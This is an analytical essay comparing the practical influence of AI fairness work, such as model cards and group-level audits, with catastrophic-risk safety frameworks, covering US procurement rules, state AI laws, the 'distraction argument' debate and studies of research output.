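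The memo carries out a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order criticizes an unnamed model for changing the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, in pictures. The description fits Gemini. The order also lists "intersectionality" among the ideas it opposes building into models. A company can still test whether a system fails older women more often than other people, since this is a measurement and not a political opinion, but the memo gives it little reason to publish the result.

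Similar methods can test for political bias and for bias between identity groups. An agency that wants more information can ask for a company's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester could request one speech supporting a Republican policy and another supporting a Democratic policy, then compare the answers. Jigsaw used the same basic technique when it changed only the identity term in a sentence. A model could pass the political test and still refuse more requests about one nationality than another.

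The requirements apply to new purchases of language models, except for national security systems. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. If a supplier refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for a model card. Companies also run their own tests, and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok notes that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias", although the government was already using Grok. Hickok's organisation has lobbied for stricter procurement rules, but the criticism of the cards is well founded, because the memo describes what they often include without specifying what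 they must include.

Hickok also complains that reports of bad answers usually go only to the company that made the model. This is less convincing, because the memo also requires each agency to set up its own process for employees to report bad answers.

### Direct references to model cards and safety frameworks

A direct reference to model cards is better evidence of their influence than a resemblance, because two documents can look alike when they address the same problem. The three state laws and the federal memo name model cards, as does recital 89 of the EU AI Act, which is part of the law's explanatory introduction. The recital encourages but does not require developers of free and open-source AI components, other than general-purpose models, to use "model cards and data sheets".

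None of these texts credits Google or Mitchell and colleagues. The state laws use the card only as a place to put information that the laws specify. They are good evidence that lawmakers knew the format and considered it normal, but not that lawmakers adopted its original purpose of showing how well a model works for different people.

The references to safety frameworks go further. SB 53's introductory findings state that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them report enough. The New York law has nearly the same sentence. Both laws require large developers to have a framework covering much of what companies had already put in theirs, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and reviews before release. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn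 years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. The findings don't mention Google, so they are better evidence of the industry's influence than of DeepMind's.

Regulators can also influence companies. In July 2025, the EU's code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, and that September Google added a threshold for it to the Frontier Safety Framework. Google may have been planning this anyway, and the timing alone can't show whether the code prompted it.

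State legislators also considered requiring checks that companies had not already adopted. According to a California Assembly analysis, one version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. New York also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from its bill and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois then required audits from 2028, two years earlier than the California draft.

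## Which approach had more practical effect

Fairness work has spread further, but the catastrophic-risk approach now has more influence over what frontier developers publish and when they release their strongest models. Which of these matters more depends on what counts as an effect. Four tests are useful:

- Spread: how many organisations have taken up the practice.
- Content: whether published documents contain what the people behind the practice wanted.
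- Decisions: whether a company changed, delayed or withdrew a product.
- Law: whether anyone now has a legal duty to follow the practice.

| Test | Fairness work | Catastrophic-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 67% of 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face have a model card | 16 companies promised safety frameworks at Seoul |
| Content | Gemini 3 Pro's card has no results by group | The same card reports how many cybersecurity challenges the model solved |
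| Decisions | Three companies improved their face analysis within seven months of Gender Shades | Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public for 13 days |
| Law | EU rules on testing high-risk systems by group, now due in December 2027 | California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, since January 2026 |

The adoption figures are hard to compare. Anyone can upload a model and write a card, but few companies train models powerful enough to need a safety framework, so 16 companies may be a large share of them. How far the fairness approach spread also depends on which practice is counted. Model cards spread widely, but disaggregated evaluation did not, and about two-thirds of developers' release reports contain nothing on unequal performance.

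The focus on severe risks has clearly had more effect on the content of Google's documentation. The difference is smaller across the industry, because only four of the 13 companies in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index got credit for publishing risk-test results alongside the model.

The two approaches are closest on the test of decisions. The face-analysis companies improved their products, and a retest measured the improvement. Google's restriction on Argon was temporary, and nobody knows whether it prevented an attack. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) reports that Google released its next model in the same way, first to selected users on October 28 and then to developers, businesses and consumers on November 10. That gap was also 13 days. Some of this delay could be ordinary launch planning, but caution is the likelier explanation for Argon, because Google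 had said it couldn't rule out that Argon had reached levels in its framework.

New York City's rule requiring bias audits of hiring software took effect in 2023, two and a half years before California's law on frontier models. Older laws against discrimination also apply when a company uses AI to hire people or lend money, so fairness depends less on new legislation than catastrophic risk does. But California requires the largest frontier developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, while no current law requires any frontier developer to publish error rates by group.

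### The case for fairness work

Fairness work arguably changed more, because work on severe risks uses its format, the model card. Google summarises its tests for severe risks on the last page of a model card, and three American states let developers report catastrophic risks in one. Publishing a document with every model was already normal, so DeepMind's researchers did not need to persuade the industry to do it.

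The audits are also the best evidence that either approach has made a product work better for its users. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% in a little over a year, and there is no comparable figure for catastrophic risk.

The argument about format is weaker than it looks, because without model cards California could have asked for the same information in a "safety report", and readers would have learned just as much. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" deserves credit for making publication routine, but not for test results that it didn't call for. The argument about audits is better, though the audits' clearest success involved one kind of product, and IBM's improved service still misclassified 17% of darker-skinned women.

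### The case for the catastrophic-risk approach

A model card describes a model, whereas a safety framework also commits the company to a response. Under Google's framework, a model at a critical capability level needs extra safeguards and internal approval before release. If a model card shows that a system fails older men twice as often as everyone else, the company doesn't have to do anything about it. Even the Ethical AI team's audit procedure gave the auditors no veto.

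This is a large practical advantage because someone decides before the test what result would be bad enough to matter, and the result goes to people who can stop a launch. California has also made it legally risky for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

Developers could use the same structure for fairness. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee for mandatory review. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Most other frameworks have no threshold at which unequal treatment of racial groups triggers safeguards. Much of the catastrophic-risk approach's influence may therefore come from a procedure that fairness researchers could also have used, if companies had agreed.

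The main objection is that companies set their own thresholds and can move them. Google released Argon and Carbon within two weeks of giving selected users access, so a sceptic could say that the framework did not stop it from selling anything. The framework did affect more than the order in which customers got the models, because the public version of Argon had safeguards that the vetted defenders' version lacked. But Google might have added some of these anyway, since a major cyberattack with its model would be very bad for business.

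### The case against ranking them

The two approaches address different kinds of harm, and only one kind happens often enough to be counted. For example, if an audit leads a company to fix a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 1,000 qualified applicants a year, the company can run the old and new versions on the same applications and compare the results.

Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, this saves five lives a year. But the chance of at least one such attack in a decade is about 1% without the safeguard and 0.5% with it. Ten years without an attack would be almost equally likely either way, so they would provide almost no evidence of whether the safeguard worked. The initial 1 in 1,000 figure would also be a guess.

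Even with perfect figures, someone would have to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death. Reasonable people will disagree, and some will refuse to compare the two.

This is a good reason not to claim that one approach has prevented more harm. We can still compare what companies and lawmakers did, because their actions leave a record in both cases. The contrast is also less sharp than the example suggests. Cyberattacks are frequent, so researchers could look for changes in smaller attacks that involve AI. And a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to one group can cause harm that nobody counts.

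### What would have happened without the Google teams?

Documentation could have had a large effect even if the Ethical AI team made little difference to it. The main evidence about the team's influence is that four documentation proposals appeared in 2018: datasheets, the University of Washington's data statements, IBM's FactSheets and model cards. Gebru worked on both datasheets and model cards, so the four were not fully independent. But IBM and the University of Washington reached similar ideas separately, and IBM published two months before Google.

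This implies that even without the Google team, developers would probably have had a standard document to fill in, and it might have been much the same document under another name. FactSheets are the closest substitute, and their wider scope resembles that of today's system cards.

Without the Google team, model documentation might have taken longer to spread, because IBM's document was more work to write and someone would still have had to promote the idea. The team clearly influenced early adopters. OpenAI, for example, credited the model cards paper in its 2019 card for GPT-2. The name "model card" now also appears in legislation. The team can therefore claim credit for the name, the short format and probably some of the speed of adoption.

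The part of the model card that developers adopted least was the team's most distinctive request, to report results by group, including intersectional groups. The parts that spread furthest, such as the model's description and licence, are the ones another group would most likely have introduced if the team had not.

DeepMind does poorly on the same test. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI published one that December, while DeepMind's first version came out in May 2024. The practice had already begun, and state legislators could have cited the other companies' frameworks as evidence of an industry norm. Google would probably have needed a framework by February 2025, the deadline that companies accepted at Seoul, so DeepMind's work probably gave Google one about nine months earlier.

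DeepMind has a stronger claim to influence through "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper it led that came out in May 2023, before any of these frameworks. But the paper's co-authors included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the three companies already shared the idea of testing for dangerous abilities, and the other two might have acted on it without the paper.

Both teams' work inside Google was harder for outsiders to replace. An IBM researcher could have invented something like the model card, but could not have had the quiet chat with a Gmail engineer that led Google to remove gendered pronouns from Smart Reply. Similarly, Anthropic's framework does not bind Google. Without its own framework in 2026, Google would have had less reason to hold Argon back.

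Gender Shades supports the case for the fairness approach, but it predates Gebru's time at Google, so it is not evidence of what the Ethical AI team achieved.

### The argument that catastrophe is a distraction

If concern about catastrophic risk takes attention and money away from present harms, its successes have a downside that the four tests don't measure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, funding and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely future disasters leaves less for people whom AI already harms, who have to wait until the speculative risks have been dealt with.

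Some prominent researchers do rank the risks this way. Silva quotes an interview in which Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks Gebru described in "Stochastic Parrots". Hinton said the possibility of machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres took the criticism further in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies, from transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves) to longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). In DAIR's summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence has roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition are still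 widespread in the movement. They also accuse its members of harming marginalised groups and concentrating power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

According to Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that developers should build well-scoped systems instead. This fits Gebru's earlier work, because a system with a defined task can have an intended use and an error rate.

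The paper makes a historical claim and a practical one, and they need different evidence. Even if the historical claim is right, it can't show that present harms now get less money or attention, or that a model is unable to help someone make a weapon. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan also doubts that such a loose collection of beliefs explains much, and asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". The practical claim is more important here, since companies could use talk of future dangers to avoid questions about their current products, whatever the origins of that talk.

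*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction argument into two steps: talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts people from the harms that AI causes today. Both steps are open to question. The investment may instead have come from ChatGPT and then increased fear about where AI was heading, and more investment need not reduce work on present harms. According to the paper, however, technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract people from those harms.

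### Does it change what the public worries about?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

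In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. In the third study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

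As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

In the second study, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third and largest study, so chance is a plausible explanation.

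In the third study, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated both kinds of harm as about equally serious if they did happen.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants answered soon after reading five items. The main ratings also allowed them to be very worried about both kinds of risk at once, whereas a company with a fixed budget has to divide its spending between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly finds that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

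### Has safety research crowded out ethics research?

Research papers are closer to a measure of resources than opinions are. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 |

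Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025, but ethics research also grew. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size. These figures show no sign that safety research displaced ethics research, though ethics research might have grown even faster without the competition.

Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risks, dangerous capabilities, scheming or controlling an untrustworthy model, so the growth in safety papers was not all growth in research on catastrophes. Almost three-quarters of the papers were about understanding how models work internally, trying to make them misbehave, or training them to follow human intentions. Developers may do more research on catastrophes themselves and publish it in system cards, which the study didn't cover.

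Silva's stronger criticism is that safety researchers overlook some of the people they want to protect. Only eight of the 2,182 abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. These counts are low partly because the classification put most work on social bias under ethics. But research showing that toxicity filters and other safeguards can harm speakers of African American English was also published as ethics research. The criticism applies to safeguards against severe risks too. A filter that blocks questions about weapons will also block some harmless ones, and a developer needs disaggregated evaluation to learn whether it blocks some groups' questions more often.

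*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how much the ethics and safety research communities engage with each other. It covers 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. A language model classified 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers as never referring to the other field. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University.

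Most references to the other field were superficial. Only 163 papers, fewer than 5%, engaged seriously with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Few papers rejected the other field outright, though this was more common in ethics (1.5% of papers) than in safety (0.3%). The most common topic connecting the two fields was whose values an AI system should follow.

Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together, because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Among 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same community. The links between the two communities also seemed to depend heavily on a few people, but so would the links in most networks with this shape. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, compared with 53% when the researchers shuffled the labels at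 random.

These studies show that the two groups are separate, not that one is displacing the other. Groups that ignore each other can still compete for the same jobs and grants, or they can grow side by side. Silva's figures fit side-by-side growth better, at least at academic conferences.

### What companies pay for

The case for displacement is stronger inside companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies, including Google DeepMind, and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing models before release. Their interest in bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues conclude that only academic researchers still pay attention to it.

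This matches the drop in what developers report about bias when they release models. That reporting fell most between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers in Silva's sample rose from 160 to 580. The timing suggests a connection, but ChatGPT had just changed the industry, and the drop may also reflect competition to sell products that barely existed two years earlier.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses or problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Commercial pressure explains the neglect of bias, misinformation and faulty medical advice, because companies have little to gain from publishing faults in products they already sell. Concern about catastrophes would explain the neglect of misinformation and faulty medical advice less well. Politics may also be a cause. The developer's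 employee who told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority mentioned the political climate, and the US government has since made "woke AI" a reason to reject a supplier.

Others do see a bias in funding. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited means, receive "outsized resources". AlgorithmWatch thinks this is because their ideas suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

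Published papers only partly reflect company budgets, because a company can test for bias without publishing the results. A record of a company moving staff or money from fairness to severe risks would be better evidence. Google has moved its responsible-AI staff several times, but it refused to give Tech Brew such figures in 2022.
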